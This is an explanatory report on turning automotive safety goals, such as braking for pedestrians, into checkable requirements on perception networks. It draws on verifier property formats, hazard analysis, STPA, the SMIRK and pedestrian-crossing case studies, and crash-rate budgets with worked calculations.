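# Deriving neural network requirements from system safety goals

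## What a safety goal says and what a network verifier can check

Deriving neural network requirements from system safety goals means starting from a demand on a whole machine, for instance that a car must not run into pedestrians, and working out conditions that engineers can prove or test on one trained part of that machine. Most published derivations concern automated driving, and a few concern aviation. The task is difficult because safety engineers write their demands in terms of vehicles, people and collisions, while the tools that analyse neural networks accept only statements about a network's numerical inputs and outputs.

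### A car that must brake for a pedestrian

For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might have a camera that delivers ten images a second. A neural network, the detector, marks each pedestrian in an image with a box. A tracker joins the boxes from successive images into one moving object, and a planner works out whether the car will hit that object and, if so, applies the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, with its complete safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a simulator.

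The detector is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A *hazard* is a behaviour or state of the system that can, in some situation, lead to harm. The obvious hazard here is the car keeping its speed with a pedestrian in its path. Another is the car braking hard when nobody is in the way, since the driver behind may not stop in time. A *safety goal* is a top-level requirement on the whole system that addresses a hazard, such as "brake for a pedestrian on a collision course".

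A hazard can arise even when nothing malfunctions. Car makers work with two standards that, as Borg and colleagues explain, cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. A pedestrian detector that fails to detect a person in dark clothing falls under SOTIF.

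The safety goal applies only within the *operational design domain*, or ODD, which is the stated set of road, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions in which the system is meant to work. Within the ODD, the designers assign each part of the car a *component requirement*, for example that the detector must report a pedestrian in the car's path from at least 21 metres away. A *network property* is a condition on the network's inputs and outputs alone, with no reference to pedestrians or distances in metres, so engineers can check it without the rest of the car.

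### The form a verifier accepts

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property and tries to prove the property. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey such programs and give the common form of the question. In the letters P and Q it is:

for every input x in a set P, the output N(x) lies in a set Q.

For a camera network, x is the list of all pixel values in one image and N is the function the network computes. One instance is robustness, for which the engineer picks an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly. P then contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small number ε, and Q contains every output in which the correct class still has the highest score. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that most properties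 in the literature have this input-output form and that robustness is the most discussed. They also point out that the choice of ε matters a great deal. If ε is tiny, the proof reveals little about the network's real robustness, and if it is large, P includes images that should get a different answer.

A proof shows that no input in P, tested or not, produces an output outside Q. Testing runs the network only on chosen inputs and leaves the rest unexamined. Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, though a sound verifier may still return "unknown".

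The yearly competition for these tools uses problems of this form. Each problem consists of a network, a condition P on its input, a condition Q on its output and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The file describes a counterexample, which is an input in P with an output outside Q, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

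A deployed network computes with numbers of limited precision, but many verifiers treat it as a function on the real numbers, as *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes in its definition of the competition's query language. Very close to the edge of Q, the deployed network and the real-number version can give different results. For a car, this is a small concern compared with the choice of P and Q. The verifier has no information about that choice, so it can prove a property that is useless.

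### World, specification, requirement

The question of where such properties come from also arises for ordinary programs. Many software engineers still answer it with the account that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) and several related papers. In Zave's summary, requirements are only about the environment.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control program can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor, so whether the car gets there also depends on facts about the building. In Jackson's example, the sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car halts 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the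 sensor comes on therefore stops a rising car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If the car coasted for 12 inches instead, the same program would stop it almost 4 inches too high, even though the program has no bugs.

The general scheme has three parts. R is the requirement, a condition on the world that the customer wants to become true. S is the specification, a condition on what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world. W is the set of assumptions about how the world behaves whatever the machine does (Jackson's own letter for it is E). The engineer has to show

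W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world. If the argument needs some extra fact, that fact belongs in W, where people can inspect it and dispute it.

Where the machine ends and the world begins depends on who is building what. Jackson's example is the core of an operating system: for its developers, the programs that will run on it are part of the environment. The same holds for the detector in the braking car. If S is a specification of the network alone, then everything else in the car moves over into W, next to the road and the people on it. For the goal "brake for a pedestrian on a collision course", W must contain at least:

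- the brakes: how hard they slow the car, and how long they take to reach full force;
- the road: how much friction the tyres find on it;
- the tracker: how many detections it needs before it reports an object, and how many misses make it drop one;
- the planner: when it decides to brake, and what it does if the reported position is wrong;
- pedestrian behaviour: how fast people walk, and from where they may step into the road.

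An example with invented round figures shows how these assumptions determine the number in the component requirement. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, its braking distance v²/(2μg) is about 14 metres. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, which takes 0.2 seconds from the first to the third, and the planner and brakes need another 0.3 seconds, the car travels 7 metres in that half second. The first of the three detections must therefore come when the pedestrian is at least 21 metres away, which is the figure in the requirement above. Rain might halve the friction, which would double the braking distance to 28 metres and require the same detector in the same car to succeed at 35 metres.

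The list also exposes goals that no detector can meet. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car cannot stop from 50 km/h, however good its network. Jackson describes a similar case, in which the customer wants the lift to forget a request once the passenger who made it has got out. No program can do that with ordinary lift equipment, because the program cannot tell one passenger from another. He concludes that somebody has to change the environment. For the car, that could mean a lower speed beside parked vehicles. Otherwise the engineers must weaken R or add to W the false assumption that children do not run out from behind vans.

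False assumptions in W are, I should think on any reading of Jackson, the expensive kind of mistake.

They leave no trace in the software. Jackson writes that in such failures the program may satisfy its specification and the result may still be a disaster.

### Two gaps

Even with W written out in full, a verifier cannot yet check S for the detector, because S differs from the properties a verifier accepts in how it treats time and in the vocabulary it uses.

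The safety goal is about outcomes over time, and the network property is about one output. A car drives in a *closed loop*, the full cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which each output changes the next input. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, write the loop as a single equation for a car that keeps to its lane. With q for the state of the car (position and heading) and N for the perception step, it reads:

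q at time t+1 = f( q, g( N( s( q, e ) ) ) ), with q on the right taken at time t.

The camera s turns the state and the surroundings e, such as light and road surface, into an image. The network N estimates from the image where the lane is, the controller g turns the estimate into a steering command, and the dynamics f move the car. The safety requirement is that no sequence of states produced by this loop leaves the lane. A property of the form "for every x in P, N(x) in Q" covers N's output in only one pass through the loop. Liu and colleagues' survey does not cover closed-loop safety.

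A property that a network verifier can check may be stricter than the safety goal or too weak to ensure it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image at 60 metres, it can still detect the pedestrian in the next, so a property that forbids every miss is stricter than the goal. For this reason, Hsieh and colleagues expect an analysis of the whole system to tolerate occasional misclassifications. But twenty misses in a row last two seconds, and at 50 km/h the car covers 28 metres in that time. Borg and colleagues, citing earlier work on testing, warn that many safety violations do not show up at the level of the model.

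For small systems, engineers can use the verifier itself to check behavior over time. One set of problems in the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, covers nine control tasks in which the proposers merged the controller, the dynamics and a safety certificate into one network. The property to be verified includes forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the certified region stays there. Each state in these tasks consists of two to six numbers, which the merged network receives directly. Verifying a car with a camera this way would also require a formula for s, which maps the state of the street to the pixels. Hsieh and colleagues see no point in proving anything mathematical about s, because nobody knows exactly how the surroundings affect the image.

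The safety goal refers to pedestrians, but the property to be verified has to be written in terms of pixels. In the query language of Roy and colleagues, an engineer can compare and combine individual entries of the input and output arrays, such as the entry in row 0 and column 2, but the language has no term for a person. This is not a problem when the inputs are physical quantities, as in the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Hsieh and colleagues make the same point about lanes, which are hard to define by pixel intensities even though "stay in the lane" is a simple requirement.

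Jackson attributed this to a difference between computers and the physical world. He observes that people may argue over whether one car hit another, but not over whether somebody hit a key, because engineers designed the keyboard to make that unambiguous. Pixel values are similarly unambiguous, but somebody has to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter or a child in a pram.

In practice, engineers use examples in place of the missing definition. They collect images and label each with its *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct, which usually comes from a human annotator or a simulator. P then becomes a small neighbourhood of one such image. The object-detection problems in the 2026 competition work like this. For a given image, the property holds if, under every pixel change within a bound, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.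 These images measure 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers in colour; the lane network that Hsieh and colleagues studied takes 512 by 256, 48 times as many. The tools may come to handle larger inputs, but a proof would still cover only the neighbourhoods of the collected images. Extending the result to all pedestrians in the ODD would still require an argument outside the verifier.

### The order of the work

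Engineers can derive requirements by starting with the whole vehicle and working down to its parts. They use a hazard analysis to set the first requirements on the detector, and divide a tolerable crash rate into error rates for the parts. They then use the controller to work out how wrong perception may be before the car leaves its safe states. Because errors cause harm when several occur in a row, engineers next state requirements over sequences of images and search in simulation for sequences that end in a crash.

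Engineers next relate the requirements to pixels. They translate fog, glare and other operating conditions into changes to an image, try to specify which images a requirement covers, and examine the labels and annotation guidelines that in effect define "pedestrian". Driving networks that map camera images directly to steering commands need separate treatment because they have no list of detected objects to which a requirement could apply. Finally, someone has to combine the results and check that, together with W, they imply the goal.

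## From a hazard analysis to requirements on a pedestrian detector

In a hazard analysis, engineers start from what the car is supposed to do and work out how each function could cause harm. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) gives three prompts. The car may fail to provide a function when it should (omission), provide it when it should not (commission), or provide it wrongly. For emergency braking, omission means the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and commission means it brakes hard when it doesn't need to, which engineers call ghost braking. Each hazard leads to a requirement on the detector, and the two requirements conflict.

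### Rating the hazards

The car industry uses the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) procedure of ISO 26262. Schönemann (2019), in *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, describes how engineers split the use of the car into scenarios, look for malfunctions in each, and rate every hazard on severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would do harm) and controllability (how well the driver or others can still prevent the harm). These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management. Each safety goal takes the level of the hazard it addresses.

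For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, Borg and colleagues rate the missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rate ghost braking as severe and hardly controllable, because the driver cannot counteract it. If both hazards also get the highest exposure rating, the ISO 26262 table puts the missed pedestrian at ASIL B and ghost braking at C or D. This ranking depends on the driver's presence. Without one, nobody could make up for the missed pedestrian, and that hazard would rise to D.

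Borg and colleagues report no exposure rating, although one would have been useful. SMIRK's operational design domain excludes all other traffic, so no car can hit the braking one from behind, and it is hard to see how ghost braking could kill anybody there. The hazard does matter on the roads where such a system would actually be used.

An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a part, but it does not set a permitted miss rate for a neural network. The next step, allocating the safety goal to components, does not set one either. Schönemann divides the goal of preventing collisions with persons among sensing, planning and acting. The sensing part must then determine an object's position, size and speed within its "minimum required sensor range", and engineers still have to work out that range in metres.

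### What the standards and AMLAS ask for

ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), safety goals and their breakdown into requirements, all to address malfunctions. The current edition of Part 3, which contains the HARA, is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). A revision began in October 2024, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, was published in 2022; Borg and colleagues described an earlier draft. The standard asks engineers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as a low sun, that expose a weakness in the system. If the resulting risk is too high, they change the function and update its requirements. They then test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

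Neither standard was written specifically for machine learning. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both to AI components. It leaves the hazard analysis to the two older standards and starts from their results. One clause covers how to derive AI safety requirements, including how to define the input space, restrict output errors, and choose metrics and thresholds. The document's introduction says that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed product requirements. A car maker therefore has to work out and justify its own miss rate requirement. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision.

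The University of York's AMLAS method adds a procedure for the learned component and a template for the safety argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, and the first two concern requirements. In stage 1, engineers allocate safety requirements to the component without regard to how it works inside, taking into account any backup from other components or a human. In stage 2, they translate these into requirements that a trained model can meet. The translated requirements must always cover performance, such as accuracy, and robustness, such as coping with different light. They must also reflect which errors do harm. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, though both count as one misclassification. Finally, domain experts review the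 requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the results.

AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case of the whole system. It also gives no method for calculating the numbers in them. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) identify the lack of detailed guidance on writing such requirements and tracing them to the system's requirements as a significant gap. Hawkins is also AMLAS's first author.

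### Unsafe commands without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem, whereas a fault tree or a failure-mode analysis traces an accident to something that failed. Analysts diagram the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons why a controller might act in these hazardous ways, including an incorrect model of the world.

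Applied to the command "brake", the questions might give the following results. The examples are invented.

| How the brake command is unsafe | Example | What it suggests for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The detector misses a person in dark clothing | A limit on misses |
| Given when it does harm | The car brakes for a traffic cone with a lorry close behind | A limit on false positives |
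| Given too late | The detections come and go, so the tracker takes an extra second to confirm the person | A limit on the time to a stable detection |
| Stopped too soon | The person passes behind a lamp post, the tracker drops the track and the car releases its brakes | A limit on misses in a row once braking has begun |

In the lamp post case, the detector reports only what is visible, the tracker drops a track after the specified number of misses, and the planner releases the brakes because its list of objects is empty. Every part does what its designers intended, so an analyst looking for a failed part finds none. Molloy and McDermid explain that the planner cannot catch the mistake because it has no other source to check the output of perception against, so it has to treat that output as true.

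STPA's advantage over older methods is one of degree. Molloy and McDermid's three prompts already find the first two rows of the table without assuming that any part is broken, and Schönemann's fault tree includes uncertainty about whether an object exists. STPA adds a systematic check of timing, duration and feedback. Molloy and McDermid report that its use is growing in the car industry, but in their experience it has limitations and needs extending when a driver and an automated system share control, as they do in an assisted car. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example in an annex. STPA can show that the detector needs a limit on consecutive misses, but it produces no numbers, so the limit has to be derived from speeds, distances and the design of the tracker.

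### Stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, work through every step from hazard analysis to detector requirements for one situation. A self-driving car with a camera that takes 30 images a second approaches a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight. The requirement on the car is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where Ego is the car. They assume that people cross only at the crossing, and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross.

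From this they derive the requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Two further requirements make this more precise. The detector may miss an object in no more than 1 in 5 images, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. It must also perform as required throughout the operational design domain and despite defined component failures, such as a worn lens.

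Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 metres on a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by roughly 20 km/h every second. By this report's own calculation, these assumptions give only 25 metres. The car takes 3 seconds to stop and averages 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, while braking. At a constant 60 km/h it would cover 50 metres in that time, which suggests that the 50 metres came from multiplying the braking time by the initial speed.

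The figure may still be sensible. If braking takes 25 metres, the other 25 leave the car a second and a half to confirm the detection and apply the brakes. The car could also brake half as hard, at 2.8 metres per second squared, and use the whole 50 metres, which would probably fit the word "comfortable" better.

The factor of two matters a great deal for the detector, though, because a pedestrian at twice the distance appears half as tall in the image. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on a public set of street videos and measured its log-average miss rate, an average over many detection thresholds. The rate was 8% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. A person who measures 120 pixels at 25 metres would measure 60 at 50 metres, moving from the first group to the second.

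The 1-in-5 rule depends on the rest of the car. Gauerhof and colleagues expect that limited computing power may keep the network from identifying every object in every image, and the component that receives its output ignores changes that last only one image. At 30 images a second, five images take a sixth of a second, and the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. They had no complete pipeline to test the rule on, so nobody knows whether the trained network met it.

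The 50-centimetre limit on position error rests on a judgement that an error of this size leaves a sufficient safety margin. This conflicts with the one-metre distance given in the same paper. If the planner considers only people within one metre of the crossing, it may ignore a pedestrian standing 60 centimetres away, because the detector could place them at 1.1 metres and still be within the permitted error. To be sure of including everyone within one metre, the planner would have to consider detections up to 1.5 metres from the crossing.

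Gauerhof and colleagues mention unnecessary stopping as a further safety concern and leave it aside. None of their requirements therefore limits false alarms.

### SMIRK's numbers and where they come from

SMIRK's safety goal covers both hazards, since the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this goal into two requirements. To brake when a collision is imminent, the system must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision. To avoid braking otherwise, it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. A second network, part of what they call the safety cage, rejects these false positives.

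SMIRK's developers took the 4 seconds from an earlier braking system on which they modelled SMIRK, confirmed the figure during a research stay in Luxembourg, and checked it against braking distances at several speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. This calculation is not in the paper, and it holds only if the pedestrian is not approaching the car. SMIRK's operational design domain includes people who run at up to 15 km/h. If one of them runs towards the car, the gap closes at 85 km/h, and a collision is 4 seconds away at 94 metres. The performance requirements do not apply until 80 metres, when 3.4 seconds remain.

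The next table lists four of the six performance requirements, where each came from, and the results on the verification images, which the developers had not used in training.

| Requirement | Origin of the number | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in AMLAS | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | "Inspired by" earlier work | 0.18% | 3.2% |
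| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | "Inspired by" earlier work | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | Adapted from the crossing case | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the 50-centimetre limit taken from the crossing case. It must process 10 images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

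The 93% figure has the weakest origin. AMLAS lists an accuracy of 0.93 among what performance requirements "may include", but gives no calculation. It bases these examples on the crossing case of Gauerhof and colleagues, whose paper has no accuracy figure. Borg and colleagues write that they validated the 93% empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that a detector can reach 93%, but judging whether 93% is enough to protect pedestrians requires starting from a tolerable rate of harm.

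Even the meaning of the 93% requirement depends on the test set, because Borg and colleagues divide the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Nearly 4% of the verification images within 80 metres show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only about 96%. If 8% showed none, it would score 92% and fail the requirement.

The copied numbers are also poorly matched. If misses are independent from image to image, a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians, the most the second requirement permits, will have two or more misses in about 4% of its five-image sequences. That is four times what the fourth requirement allows. To meet the fourth requirement, the detector must miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians, so the 7% limit is of little use.

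The five-image rule changed meaning when it was reused in SMIRK. SMIRK processes 10 images a second, so five images take half a second instead of a sixth of a second, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that half second. Gauerhof and colleagues could also rely on a later component that ignores single missed images, but Borg and colleagues describe no such component in SMIRK.

The results tables in the test report also use the wrong failure limit. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must comply, which allows 1% to fail, but the tables allow 3%. With the safety cage switched on, 2.3% failed. SMIRK therefore does not meet the requirement as written, although the independent testers concluded that it met all its requirements.

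### One threshold for two hazards

The detector gives each box it draws a confidence between 0 and 1, and SMIRK accepts the box as a pedestrian if the confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false positives but adds misses. Borg and colleagues set it at 0.448 because that value met the limit on false positives with a safety margin on their development images. They therefore chose the threshold to control the ghost braking hazard, and the miss rate followed from that choice.

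On the new images, the detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. About half were pyramids, which stood in for objects that are not pedestrians. The rest were children, but the detector's boxes overlapped too little with the true ones. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would have been right for these children, even though the detections count as false positives.

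The safety cage reduced the number of false positives to 23. It also increased the misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, which is nine additional misses for every false positive it removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, where there is the least time to recover.

The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appears in the training data. The safety cage added 2,762 misses on these images, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker, according to the paper's breakdown by group. The cage had learned what normal input looks like from two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so it probably treated his work clothes as abnormal. It added only 20 misses on the internal test images, whose two pedestrians wore casual or business casual clothes.

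Borg and colleagues check the 7% limit separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and find a miss rate of 0.8%. They do not report the same check for the worker, but their tables allow an estimate. All figures walked the same scripted routes, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,592 images within 50 metres, or about 31,000. The detector missed him about 2,590 times, so his miss rate is roughly 8.4%, above the limit.

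The requirements already contained this conflict. One requires the system to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and another requires it to reject input that does not resemble the training data. Both apply to a pedestrian who looks unlike the training data. SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single wrong rejection can keep the car from braking for that person at all. STPA is meant to find unsafe commands like this, which can occur without any component failing.

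The tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK never braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the construction worker, it detected the person on the first possible image. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the person started 15 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 11 metres a second and had slowed to 3 metres a second when it hit them. In the other, the person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. Better detection could not have prevented either collision, because the detector had made no mistake.

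## Turning a crash-rate target into error rates for the network

SMIRK's developers copied most of their permitted miss rates from other papers. Engineers can instead calculate such rates from a *risk budget*, a permitted rate of harm for the whole vehicle that is divided among hazards and components.

One source for the total is a comparison with human drivers. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, assume that a human driver has a severe accident about once in 10⁵ hours and want an automated car to do 10 to 100 times better. That allows one collision in 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours. They connect this target to perception with a product:

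collision rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a situation in which such an error causes a collision

They calculate the product separately for errors that make a situation look safer than it is, such as a missed car, and errors that make it look more dangerous, such as a false alarm, then add the two products. An error counts only if it changes what the planner decides. For cars following other cars on German motorways, they conclude that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ to meet a target of one collision in 10⁶ hours.

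The product is valid only if errors and dangerous situations occur independently, as Oboril and colleagues assume. Heavy rain makes this doubtful because it both hides cars from the sensors and lengthens braking distances. Developers also can't yet measure this error rate on single images, since a miss in one image seldom changes what the car does.

### Dividing the bound on crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for arguing from a bound on crashes to error rates on single frames. A frame is one image or laser scan together with the network's output for it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) had already made such an argument for a simple braking example. ISCaP is meant for any perception task and accounts for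 conditions that make perception harder.

The bound γ is the maximum allowed probability that a randomly chosen *state* is a crash caused by misperception. A state is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, taken once per frame. A misperception is a network output that differs from the ground truth. The argument assumes that every other part of the car works as designed.

Analysts begin by dividing γ among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. With γ₁, γ₂ and so on for the patterns, the budget reads:

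γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

The patterns must not overlap, so if two scenarios can occur together, the analysts make the combination a separate pattern. The term γ_res covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. To estimate it, Salay and colleagues suggest using the American road safety agency NHTSA's list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for γ_res, but this relies on their stated, and large, assumption that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers.

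The share of each pattern is then a product of three probabilities:

γᵢ ≥ P(crash | scenario and misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | scenario) × P(scenario)

The factors in the product are the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure. A better network lowers the misperception rate but leaves the exposure roughly unchanged. The analysts must also show that every misperception-caused crash in the scenario would involve a listed misperception, because the product leaves out any that don't.

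Next, the analysts split the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception but not how the car drives, such as glare or an unusual vehicle colour. One way to find these conditions is CV-HAZOP, a checklist method for computer vision. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover the whole scenario, then

P(misperceptions | scenario) = Σⱼ P(misperceptions | scenario, condition j) × P(condition j | scenario)

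The misperceptions are still sequences, and the network handles one frame at a time. A *linking expression* closes this gap. It is a formula that gives the probability of a harmful sequence from the probability of an error in a single frame. Engineers estimate the single-frame probability on N test frames from the matching scenario and condition. If a fraction m of those frames contains the harmful error, the bound they use is

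m + z√(m(1 − m)/N), with z = 2.58 for 99% confidence.

Engineers can use the chain to derive the permitted error rates from a crash-rate target, or to calculate a bound on the crash rate from measured error rates.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern from the bottom up. A car drives at 40 km/h, or 11.11 metres a second, towards a stopped car. PointPillars, a network that detects objects in laser scans, runs at ten frames a second. The moving car starts to brake comfortably, at 2.01 metres per second squared, when it is 34.7 metres away, to stop 4 metres short. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 metres per second squared. If the network stops detecting the stopped car, the moving car may release its brakes and accelerate, and after a certain time even emergency braking is too late to prevent a crash.

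Using physics and simulation, they find that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. At that point the approaching car has slowed to 7.9 metres a second. In 0.48 seconds it accelerates to 9.4 metres a second and covers about 4.2 metres. That leaves 15.5 metres, close to the 15.4 metres it needs for emergency braking from that speed.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 5 frames. The tracker drops an object only after 9 misses in a row, so the detector must miss the stopped car 9 + 5 = 14 times. Comfortable braking from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. To keep the analysis simple, Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses among the 55 frames, consecutive or not, and treat every such approach as a crash. Both choices overstate the risk, because the tracker keeps tracking the car through scattered misses.

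If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the linking expression is the binomial formula:

P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

Scenes are divided into crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all others. The test frames come from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe.

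| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 0.973 | 0.043 |

The probabilities, weighted by the shares, add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or about one in 10,000. To estimate the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per state, so a fraction of 0.0022 of all states end such an approach. Multiplying this fraction by the probability per approach gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state for this pattern.

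By this report's own calculation, at ten states a second, or 36,000 an hour, the bound is 8 × 10⁻³ crashes an hour, or one crash in about 126 hours. The less demanding of Oboril and colleagues' targets, one collision in 10⁶ hours, is about 8,000 times stricter. Salay and colleagues offer the case as a demonstration and set no target for it. They also made the upper bound loose on purpose, so it does not show that a car with this detector would crash every 126 hours.

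Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, although the detector missed fewer cars in them than in ordinary scenes. This is because the test set has only 67 crowded frames. The miss rate of 0.045 corresponds to three missed cars, and the 99% margin raises it to 0.110. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the total would fall to about a ninth. But the margin formula is an approximation that works badly for so few misses. The exact binomial limit is about 0.154, which would raise the total about sixteenfold. The result can therefore vary by more than a factor of 100 depending on the number of crowded frames and the margin formula, even with the same detector.

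### When misses come together

More data would solve that problem, but it would not justify assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame. At ten frames a second, the scene hardly changes between frames, and an oddly shaped car has the same shape in all 55.

At the opposite extreme, misses within one approach are fully correlated, so the detector either sees the stopped car in every frame or never sees it. The probability of at least 14 misses is then the miss rate for a single frame. With the same margins and shares, this comes to 0.07 per approach and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per state, some 700 times the published bound. At 80 approaches an hour, that would mean more than five crashes an hour. No detector with these miss rates is likely to behave so badly, but far less correlation is enough to exceed the bound. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises.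 Those cars alone add 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the whole bound. They raise the measured miss rate by only about 0.001, too little to notice in a test with a margin of 0.015.

Salay and colleagues write that independence suits "typical" cars, but that for an unusual car, one miss probably means the network will miss it in all later frames too. They also expect the linking expression to vary with the cause of the error. They suggest that errors from rain may be close to independent, while errors from a reflective car body will repeat. Their case study uses the formula for independent errors throughout and leaves unusual cars to future work.

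The effect is even larger when engineers use the chain to derive a requirement. Suppose they generously allocate the entire target of one collision in 10⁶ hours to collisions with stopped cars. At 80 approaches an hour, the car may then fail in one approach out of 80 million. If misses are independent, the binomial formula permits a miss rate of about 3.8% per frame, which is within reach of a detector with a measured miss rate of 5.2%. If misses are fully correlated, the same target and driving scenario permit a miss rate of only one in 80 million.

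Engineers could avoid needing a linking expression by recording whole approaches and counting the failures. To show with 95% confidence that at most one approach in 80 million fails, they would need about 240 million approaches without a failure, or three million hours of driving. The independence assumption is attractive because it lets them use a few thousand labelled frames instead.

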